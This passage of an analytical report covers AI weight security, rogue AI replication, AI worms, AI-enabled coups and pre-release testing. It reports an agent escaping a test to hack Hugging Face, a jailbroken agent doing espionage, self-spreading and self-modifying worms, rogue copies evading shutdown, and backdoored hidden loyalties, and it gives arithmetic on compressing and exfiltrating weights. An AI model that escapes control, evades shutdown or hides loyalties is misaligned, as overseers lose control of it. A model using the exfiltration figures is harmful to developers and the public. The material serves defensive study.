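Measures against misuse often reduce the privacy of people who stay with a hosted service. An identity check can link a legal name to every prompt, and monitoring requires the company to examine what people write. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts in the alleged distillation campaigns to individual researchers. Such tracing helps catch copiers, but it also shows how much a provider can learn about its customers.

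AI companies can collect less data about their customers. An outside service could check a customer's identity and tell the company only that the customer passed, and software could scan prompts and save only the suspicious ones. But some misuse, such as distillation requests that look harmless one at a time, is visible only across many accounts. To find it, a company has to keep some information about ordinary customers long enough to compare accounts.

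Regulators are starting to examine what these services collect. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines cover chatbot memory, AI agents and leaks of training data. On December 4, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that it had been questioning several global technology companies about agents, personalised tools and the related training (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Stricter rules could make hosted services more private, but they would also limit the data that companies can use to detect misuse.

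## How do uncontrolled copies affect security and social stability?

Uncontrolled copies make some attacks easier to carry out and harder to stop, because no developer can refuse requests, limit their number or close the user's account. People have already used open-weight models for hacking and propaganda, but the best-documented attacks by AI agents came from models running on their developers' own servers. AI systems that earn enough to cover their own running costs, and coups that rely on AI workers, are still forecasts.

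### What one more victim costs

A criminal who attacks companies through a hosted model pays for every request, and the developer may notice and cut off the account. A criminal with a private copy has to pay for chips instead. An AI worm can avoid that cost by running on the machines it has taken over, as Guan and colleagues designed theirs to do. The victims then supply the hardware and electricity, so each additional victim costs the attacker almost nothing.

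If F is the cost of preparing an attack, N is the number of victims and c is the marginal cost, then

cost per victim = F ÷ N + c

As an invented example, suppose a skilled human team spends $5,000 on each target, while a worm costs $200,000 to build and nothing to spread. The average victim is worth $100 to the attacker. The human team would lose money on almost everyone, so it would attack only the few richest targets. If the worm reached 10,000 victims, it would cost $20 per victim and make a profit of $800,000. Attackers could then profit from small firms and households that a skilled human team would have ignored.

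Ordinary worms such as WannaCry spread at almost no cost, though each carries only a fixed set of attacks. NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused over $10 billion in damage. Both exploited a flaw that people could have patched months earlier. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm would spread as widely and also tailor its attacks to each machine, which until now has required expensive experts.

A marginal cost of zero leaves out what the attacker spends on collecting the ransom, laundering it and avoiding arrest. The worm's test network had planted weaknesses and no antivirus software or active firewall. In the main tests, the model ran on a shared pool of chips, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have on stolen hardware alone. An AI worm could plausibly do damage on NotPetya's scale, but the experiment doesn't show that one could do so against working defences.

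### Attacks that have already happened

The clearest case of state use involved a hosted model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Guan and colleagues describe it as the first documented large-scale campaign of its kind and say a jailbroken Claude agent did 80% to 90% of the work. Because Claude ran on Anthropic's own service, the company could study the activity and ban the accounts.

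Hackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that prompted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands for searching infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence unit. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's service, so revoking its access keys would have disabled that part of the attack. A version that ran its own copy of Qwen would not have depended on those keys, but it would have needed somewhere to store the model, which is a much larger file.

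Nobody knows how common fully private use is, but the tools for it are available. Air and colleagues point out that every model that completed their test of hacking and copying is publicly available and that the harnesses are open source. Criminals therefore don't have to steal a leading model to try something similar.

### Copies that pay their own way

A person doesn't necessarily have to run the attack. In 2024 METR set out a scenario called rogue replication, in which AI systems earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR's definition requires that they can acquire the resources they need to operate without humans, keep those resources and evade shutdown. The scenario depends on four assumptions:

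- A sufficiently capable model gets loose, through a public release, a theft or its own escape.
- Each copy earns more than it costs to run.
- Copies can buy, rent or steal chips without revealing what they are.
- Copies spread faster than people can find and remove them.

*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay from CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris, reduces the second assumption to whether an AI system can continuously earn $1 an hour by itself if a chip costs $1 an hour. Once a system can do this, the essay predicts, growth will be roughly exponential and then level off.

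To multiply quickly, a copy has to earn more than its rent. Suppose each new copy runs on one chip and has to start with a week's rent, or $168. A copy that earns $1.50 an hour has $12 a day left after rent, so it takes 14 days to pay for another. To double every three days, each copy would need $56 a day left after rent, which means earning about $3.33 an hour. A larger model that needs ten chips would have to earn ten times as much. Copies that steal computing power don't face this limit, so they could spread much faster.

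One reply to the essay argues that competition would reduce these earnings. Companies can legally run huge numbers of the same models and will keep adding copies as long as the work is profitable. That should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the chips, leaving rogue copies almost no profit to fund their growth. This objection is a good one for rogue copies that do honest work. It is weaker for those that commit fraud or extortion, because lawful companies don't compete in those markets, though criminals using their own AI systems would.

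Another critic doubts that rogue copies could matter much even if they survived. They would have to operate at the fringes of society and evade the police while competing with AI companies that have far more computing power. As their population grew, it would use more money and electricity and become easier to find. The critic worries more about the millions of other AI systems that people would deliberately give sensitive work.

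Defenders of the scenario respond that people would struggle to remove every rogue copy, though they don't claim the copies would control a large share of the world's chips. They argue that small groups of copies could operate separately, pay people to buy chips for them, and rent space from data centres that do few checks on customers. Some providers already rent out servers with eight high-end chips without checking identity. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether copies would survive than about how much harm the survivors could do.

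Whether uncontrolled copies would evolve is also disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that copies which hide better or earn more will replace those that don't. But selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next. Copies with identical weights differ only in their prompts, notes and harnesses, so selection would have little effect unless the copies also changed themselves. Some variation is possible, since Guan and colleagues' worm could modify its own code, and an agent with enough chips could fine-tune its weights. No one knows how quickly this would produce anything more dangerous.

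METR has become less able to rule out rogue replication on engineering grounds. In its late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours and 42 minutes. A deliberately aggressive forecast put that figure at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that even a model that reached 20 hours would not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, partly because agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests. It judged rogue replication very unlikely over the following six months.

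METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An AI system needs the skills used in those projects to install software, but to stay hidden for months it also needs the skills at which the agents were weaker.

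### How fast defenders would have to work

A simple model shows what matters in a contest between copying and removal. Suppose the number of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove a fraction r of them each day. If there are N copies today, tomorrow there will be

N × 2^(1/d) × (1 − r)

The population stops growing when these two factors cancel out, which happens at

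r = 1 − 2^(−1/d)

If the number of copies doubles every three days, one copy becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) in 30 days. Defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to keep the number level.

| Doubling time | Copies after 30 days, starting from one | Daily removal needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1.1 billion | 50% |
| 3 days | about 1,000 | 21% |
| 7 days | about 20 | 9% |
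| 30 days | 2 | 2% |

Small differences in the removal rate have large effects. If copies double every three days and 15% are removed each day, one copy becomes about eight in a month, instead of the 1,000 there would be without removal. At a removal rate of 25% a day the population shrinks, but 1,000 copies would take about four months to fall to one, compared with 15 days at 50%. Starting removal early also helps. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and in nine days a population that doubles every three days grows eightfold without removal.

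The model's biggest weakness is that nobody has measured its inputs outside a laboratory:

- The doubling time. Anthropic's researchers expected a small replicator to take days to double, but they have not observed one in the wild.
- The removal rate. It depends on how many copies defenders can find, and the easy ones go first. The survivors would probably be better hidden, so r would fall over time.
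- The number of suitable machines. Growth has to slow as a worm runs out of them.
- Reinfection. A cleaned machine counts as removed only if the worm can't get back in.

Even the assumption of steady doubling is doubtful. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. The worm started with one copy and had about 21 after seven days. After 30 days, it would have about 90 copies if it kept adding the same number each day, or about 500,000 if it kept multiplying at the same daily rate. The first and last counts fit both projections, so the shape of the curve is needed to distinguish them. The experiment's 33 machines are also too few to show what would happen on the open internet.

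The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional and unofficial offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AI systems by November 2026 and a million by April 2027. Of these, 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare and 3% pursue destructive goals. November 2026 has passed, and nobody has publicly confirmed even one self-supporting population. A few well-hidden copies could have escaped notice, though 100,000 would have been hard to miss.

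### Shutting down copies that have spread

A 2026 framework from Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute covers how to respond after an AI system has escaped human control. It uses the second *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI called the summer's break-in at Hugging Face "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). The incident didn't meet that definition, because OpenAI still had the weights on its own servers and could switch the model off. If a copy were running elsewhere, people would have to find the machines before they could shut it down.

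If the copies rent their chips, cloud providers can close the accounts. This is the simplest option, and checking customers' identities would make it more effective. But the provider has to notice the copies first, and it has some reason not to look closely at an account that earns it money. Closing accounts also does nothing about copies on hijacked or privately owned machines.

The nearest precedent for dealing with copies on hijacked machines is taking down a botnet, a network of infected devices under one controller. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. They later sent the infected machines an update that removed it, but Emotet was back by November. The WannaCry malware was easier to stop because it checked for a particular web address before spreading. When a researcher registered that address,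 the spread largely stopped.

An AI worm that puts its model on several machines, as Guan and colleagues' did, may have no such weak point. But only 5 of the 33 machines in their test network counted as having suitable chips, and the copies on the other machines relied on those 5. Defenders could therefore look for machines with suitable chips first, because a worm that loses its model can no longer adapt, even if it still controls thousands of infected cameras.

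Ordinary security measures still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to dividing networks into separate segments, cancelling stolen passwords and keys, isolating infected machines and patching. Each removes routes the worm needs, however well it reasons. Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker arrives. That seems promising inside one company's network, but releasing a benevolent worm onto other people's machines would raise many of the same problems as releasing a hostile one.

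Deciding who is allowed to act may be the hardest part of responding to uncontrolled copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that an organisation believes it has retired but that keep running across other people's systems. Their actions may still be traceable to that organisation, but nobody has the authority to shut them all down. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. A government that mistook a rogue system for a foreign attack could retaliate against the wrong country.

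RAND has also examined what a government could do in an extreme emergency. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone:

- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground. It could damage electronics over a wide area, including those in power grids and hospitals, but some data centres might survive.
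- A global internet shutdown. This would separate the copies from one another and from their income. However, the internet has no central switch, food and medicine deliveries depend on it, and a copy stored on a disk could start again once the connection returned.
- Specialised "tool" AI that hunts the rogue system. Someone would have to build it in advance, trust it on millions of unfamiliar machines, and keep it under control as well.

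According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of these measures is reliable, given their massive uncertainties, catastrophic side effects and prohibitive practical barriers. The first two could easily do more harm than the AI system, unless it was already threatening a very large number of lives. Prevention looks much easier and less harmful, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) accordingly recommends better protection for model weights as part of preparing for an emergency.

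### Propaganda and trust

Influence operations are campaigns to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, was using its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 to write articles. The network had moved away from Western AI services, which can close a propagandist's account.

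Generating articles costs almost nothing. At the price RAND gave in 2024, under half a cent per thousand tokens, 10,000 articles of 700 tokens each cost at most $35. Finding readers is much harder. CopyCop shows that self-hosted models can fill hundreds of websites, but we can't tell from the number of articles how many people read them, let alone how many changed their minds. Social media companies can still remove the accounts that spread the articles, whichever model wrote them.

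Fake recordings may do more damage per item. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The voice reportedly came from ElevenLabs, a commercial service, which suspended the user responsible. If the caller had used a private voice model, no company could have cut off their access to it.

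Convincing fakes can also make people doubt real recordings. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on a real recording can call it fake. Uncontrolled copies add to this problem because people who use them to make fakes can remove the labels and watermarks, so a missing label doesn't prove that a recording is real. Signed records from cameras and news organisations could help, but most genuine recordings don't have them yet.

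Some people expect a much broader loss of trust. In a reply to the CeSIA essay, one writer imagines AI systems compromising so many banks and devices that people would prize old computers that had been offline since before it happened. The writer considers this far more plausible than human extinction. The scenario is speculative, and nothing observed so far is close to it.

### Copied workers and hidden loyalties

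The people who legitimately control AI copies may be the most able to misuse them for political power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It names heads of state, military officials and leaders of the main AI projects as the most likely to try.

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons could do much of these people's work instead. A leader could then run thousands of copies, all with the same loyalty.

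In a hypothetical plot known to 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret is about 13%. If only five people know, that chance rises to about 95%. Replacing the other 195 people with obedient software would remove most of the chances for someone to expose the plot out of conscience.

Forethought describes three risk factors for a coup. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader, it could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities a coup needs. A secret loyalty would be a kind of backdoor. A model might work normally for a whole government while favouring one person when it mattered, and every copy would behave the same way. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a self-described rough research note, lists foreign states, company insiders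 and misaligned AI systems as those who might plant such a backdoor by corrupting the training data.

A simple secret loyalty is technically plausible because some backdoors survive further training and are hard to find. Helping someone take over a country would require much more than a backdoor, since the model would have to recognise opportunities, act on them over months and avoid detection. No public evidence shows that anyone has deployed a model with such a loyalty.

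Copying also makes the plotters easier to expose, because investigators who find the hidden loyalty in one copy have found it in all of them. Arresting one human conspirator, by contrast, may reveal little about the rest. Outside inspection could therefore be quite effective if inspectors know the model exists and can examine the version people actually use.

Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagree about how this danger relates to AI systems taking power for themselves. One view is that a successful human coup would be reassuring about alignment, because AI systems capable of taking over a country would have handed it to the person giving the orders. The reply is that attempting such a coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to give AI systems enormous power with few trustworthy people left to supervise them. On this view, a coup might mostly replace futures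 in which nobody seizes power, rather than futures in which AI does. It seems right to me that an attempt would make an AI takeover easier, though how often it would end badly for the plotters depends on how reliably the systems obey.

Open weights make it harder for one group to keep strong models to itself, because rivals, journalists and opposition parties can run them too. If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a leader's advantage in ability won't last long, but it might last long enough for a coup, and whoever owns the most chips could still run the most copies. But publishing the weights also gives a capable AI workforce to every government and armed group that can afford to run it, including those that no outsider can inspect.

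## How can model weights be protected before release?

A developer can make its weights slow and difficult to steal. Established security methods should stop most criminals, but no developer has shown that it can keep out the most capable state agencies. The most useful measures either reduce the number of ways to reach the weights or limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

### RAND's five levels

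RAND defined each security level by the class of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage, access logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews | Not specified |
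| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, hardened interfaces, approval by two people, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

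A layer counts as independent if it should still hold after every other layer has failed. The higher levels need more independent layers because state agencies can stockpile zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about.

RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another, because a thief needs only one route. A company with excellent network security could still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

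### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer has to know where its weights are before it can protect them. At SL2, researchers may make extra copies on other servers, as long as the developer finds and secures them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places and an employee can't simply make another copy.

The developer then cuts the number of people with access. For SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted total access cut to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

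Most staff don't need to read the weights, so the developer can give them a hardened interface that performs only certain tasks. For ordinary use, it accepts and returns text. Interfaces for research are harder to design. Even with a function that returns only one chosen weight, someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings give full access to the weights, so they would fail RAND's test.

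Changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people. If, hypothetically, one employee in 200 secretly worked for a thief, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be disloyal only about once in 40,000 times. Disloyal colleagues might arrange to approve each other's changes, but rotating the approvers makes this harder. A hacker who controls two employees' computers could also propose a change at midnight and approve it minutes later. RAND therefore suggests a wait of at least 24 hours at SL4, so that other people have time to object.

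### Insiders and outside testers

An employee can help a spy without knowing it. RAND notes that a recruiter can pretend to work for anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hand files to a spy posing as a transparency campaigner.

RAND's SL3 programme includes background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting could therefore catch some thefts early, but in most of these cases nobody had noticed anything to report.

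Developers also need people to attack their defences. At SL3, an elite outside team gets the system's design, its code and employee logins so that it can imitate an insider as well as a hacker. At SL4, the developer also runs software inside the protected area that repeatedly attempts to connect to the internet, because a successful connection would show that the isolation has failed.

Many companies also run bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who find and report flaws. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) describes a break-in under one of these programmes. Developers can fix the flaws that a break-in exposes, but one team's failure to get in doesn't show that others would fail too.

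### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or on the move, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. At that moment, someone who controls the computer might be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware. In a well-designed version:

1. The AI chip proves its identity with a key that its maker built in, and proves that it is running approved software.
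2. If both checks pass, the developer sends it the encrypted weights.
3. The chip decrypts them in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.
4. It runs only code that the developer has audited and signed.
5. It releases the model's answers, but has no function for releasing the weights or their key.

A hacker who took over the surrounding computer would then find only encrypted files. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips weren't ready for everyday use and didn't protect against physical attacks.

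The technology still had gaps in March 2026, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a weakness in that processor could undermine the chips' protection. Commercial designs weren't intended to protect against physical attacks. They also couldn't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. Chips take years to design, so developers have to ask manufacturers for better protection long before they need it.

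### How long a limit on outgoing data delays a thief

As IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or read it out over the phone. If a cable physically can't carry more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls every computer behind it still can't send out more than that. For a thief using the whole allowance:

time = size of the file ÷ (compression factor × data allowed out per day)

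A thief would need about 2.2 hours to send out a terabyte of model weights at 1 gigabit per second, but 100 days if outbound data were capped at 10 gigabytes a day. Compressing the weights to half their size first would shorten that to 50 days.

A thief might be able to compress the file much further. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could store each weight in only 4 bits, or take only a useful part of the model, and to plan as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress weights by 16 to 100 times. Thieves can compress weights more than usual because they can accept a file that takes a lot of work to unpack, while ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly.

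| Data allowed out | Full terabyte | Half size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, with no daily cap | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 12 hours | 90 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 5 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 50 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 10 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |

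The last row follows RAND's example for SL4, in which data totalling no more than 5% of the weights' size can leave in a year. The compression figures might be too pessimistic for a developer that already stores its model in a compact form, because that file could not be compressed as much.

### Why the cap can't be zero

A cap on outgoing data must be large enough to let the model's answers through to users. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap that allowed all that text out would also allow someone to copy out the weights in about a day.

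Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. Text is usually easier to compress than weights, because a language model can predict much of it. In that post's tests on real chatbot conversations, a general language model reduced text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to about 9%. The lower figure would allow a cap of roughly 100 gigabytes a day.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model outside the protected area ask a stronger one inside it ten yes-or-no questions, each answered with one bit. They suggest that a developer could eventually keep its most capable models behind the strictest limits on outgoing data and let weaker ones write the full replies. But the questions closed only 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, so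 the method isn't reliable enough for customers.

If the defender compresses text tenfold and the thief compresses weights sixteenfold, compression helps the thief slightly more. At 100 gigabytes a day, the thief could extract the weights in 15 hours. A cap on outbound data gives little protection to a model with hundreds of millions of users unless the developer can also detect the theft quickly.

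Caps are more promising before release, when only staff need the model's output. The same post estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers and their agents received a total of 5 gigabytes of model output a week. At that rate, 1,000 employees would receive about 36 gigabytes a day, or under 4 after tenfold compression. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day could be practical for an unreleased model, though a company running thousands of research agents might need more.

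A thief who uses the whole allowance for outgoing data blocks everyone else's answers, which people would notice. To stay hidden, the thief has to take a small share and wait longer, or disguise the weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could have produced each answer by running normally, which could catch a compromised server that hides data in its replies.

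RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and unlikely to affect legitimate work much, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different systems, since the limits look useful for an unreleased model with a few thousand users but much less so for a popular chatbot.

### Why SL5 was out of reach, and what has changed

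In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". It didn't think standard methods and existing products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state, and developers need an internet connection to serve customers. RAND wanted a new kind of tamper-resistant device that would hold a model and answer prompts but could never output the weights. Banks and internet companies already use similar devices to protect secret keys, which are tiny compared with an AI model.

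Thiergart and colleagues' draft focuses on models that a company uses internally, which avoids the problem of serving customers. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from leading AI companies. Their main example is a company that is close to automating its own AI research and may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. They expect an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

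The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within that network, each in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. The rooms have no wireless devices and almost no windows, and their shielding blocks the faint signals that equipment gives off. Two authorised people have to be present at all times.

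This is much more specific than RAND's outline, but it is still a first draft, and it covers mainly measures that take years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open:

- Whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.
- Whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in incoming data, which could include a backdoor.
- Whether long-distance connections between sites can be secure. If they can't, training one model across several sites may be impractical.

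The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A staff profile from MATS, a research training programme, says the team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with leading companies. There is no public evidence that a full-size one exists. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) looks at AI data centres more broadly, analysing threats and gaps and making basic recommendations.

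Even a finished SL5 network would protect only the copies of the weights inside it. If the developer also put the weights on ordinary servers to sell access to the model, a thief could attack those servers instead.

### What the leading developers say about their security

In the most recent assessment, reported by the *Financial Times* on December 4, 2026, security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives the rating as below SL3. Either rating would leave both companies short of the level meant to stop routine state operations.

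Anthropic disputed the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since outsiders may not know about every safeguard. But Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no leading developer could yet stop them. This admission is better evidence about Anthropic's security than the anonymous accounts of the ratings.

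OpenAI has described some of its security measures but hasn't publicly matched them to a RAND level. In 2024 it said that several people had to approve access to the stored weights of its research models, that it restricted outgoing connections, and that internal and outside teams tested its defences. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show how well they work or which attackers they would stop.

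Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These were targets, and the framework didn't certify that Google had met them. By RAND's definitions, SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states.

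The Chinese developer Zhipu signed a set of international voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased weights. The commitments did not specify a security level or which attackers the companies had to be able to stop. Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its models, so for those models the promise matters mainly before release.

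The December reviews covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind or Zhipu has better or worse security. To compare all four companies usefully, the same testers would need similar access at each. They could keep the details secret and publish only the security level each company reached.

### Costs, delay and determined states

Better security is expensive, but the delays to research may be a bigger problem than the expense. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people for SL4. If each person cost, say, $500,000 a year, the team would cost $50 million a year, which a company spending hundreds of millions on a single model can afford. At SL5, all code would have to be tested and signed before it could run beside the weights, so researchers couldn't write and test code freely there. A quick experiment might have to wait for a review, and many ordinary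 software tools would be unavailable.

Companies sometimes accept delays. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next leading model by six weeks to improve safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A six-week delay can matter in a competitive industry, but it isn't long enough to design a new chip or build a shielded data centre.

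Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state agency's highest-priority operation. If they are right, a developer could spend heavily on SL5 and still lose its weights. At the other extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. Most attacks by top agencies remain secret, so public evidence can't settle this disagreement.

The pessimists' argument is much weaker against SL4 than against SL5. RAND says the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If better security forces a state to use one of its few best teams, it can attack fewer companies and may have to use zero-days it would rather save.

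Delay is also useful because it gives people time to detect the theft and stop it. Suppose security staff have an independent 5% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress. If copying takes n days, their chance of noticing before it finishes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If defenders had a 5% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, their chance of noticing it before it finished would be about 27% for a theft that takes six days and over 99% for one that takes 100 days. The 5% figure is invented, and a careful thief would be harder to notice.

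Stolen weights also lose value with age. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a thief who needs a year to copy a model will end up with one little better than those anyone can download for free. A developer therefore has to protect each model only while it is unusually capable or dangerous.

As with distillation, a thief can turn to a rival with a similar model and weaker protection. This is a good argument for common requirements or public funding. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on the American government to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

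Because SL5 is so uncertain, it makes sense for developers to reach SL3 fully and start on SL4 now, while ordering the chips and buildings that SL5 would need. They can keep fewer copies of the weights, narrow access to them and require approval by two people without new technology. These measures protect against criminals even if the best state agencies can still get in.

These measures don't protect weights that a developer deliberately publishes, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. But a developer planning to publish a model should still guard the weights until release, because tests may reveal a danger that persuades it to withhold the model, which it can only do if nobody has already taken the weights.

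## What should a developer test before releasing a model?

A developer should test what a model can do at its most dangerous, whether it lies or exceeds its instructions without being asked to, and whether its safeguards work. A developer that plans to publish the weights should repeat these tests on versions deliberately altered to cause harm. The leading companies have published frameworks for deciding which results should delay a release, but each company is still the main judge of its own results.

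### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A safety framework links a model's abilities to the protection it needs. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The developer names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use such a weapon.
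3. It tests whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If the model has reached it, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer puts matching safeguards in place before going ahead. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's include classifiers that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the weights.

Developers often act on uncertain results because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after a few days of testing an upcoming model called Astra, the company could not rule out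 Critical hacking ability. OpenAI began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it would consider crossed if progress doubled for that reason. Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling it means fitting two years' growth into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, then

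normal progress = 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled progress = 9 × 9 = 81 times

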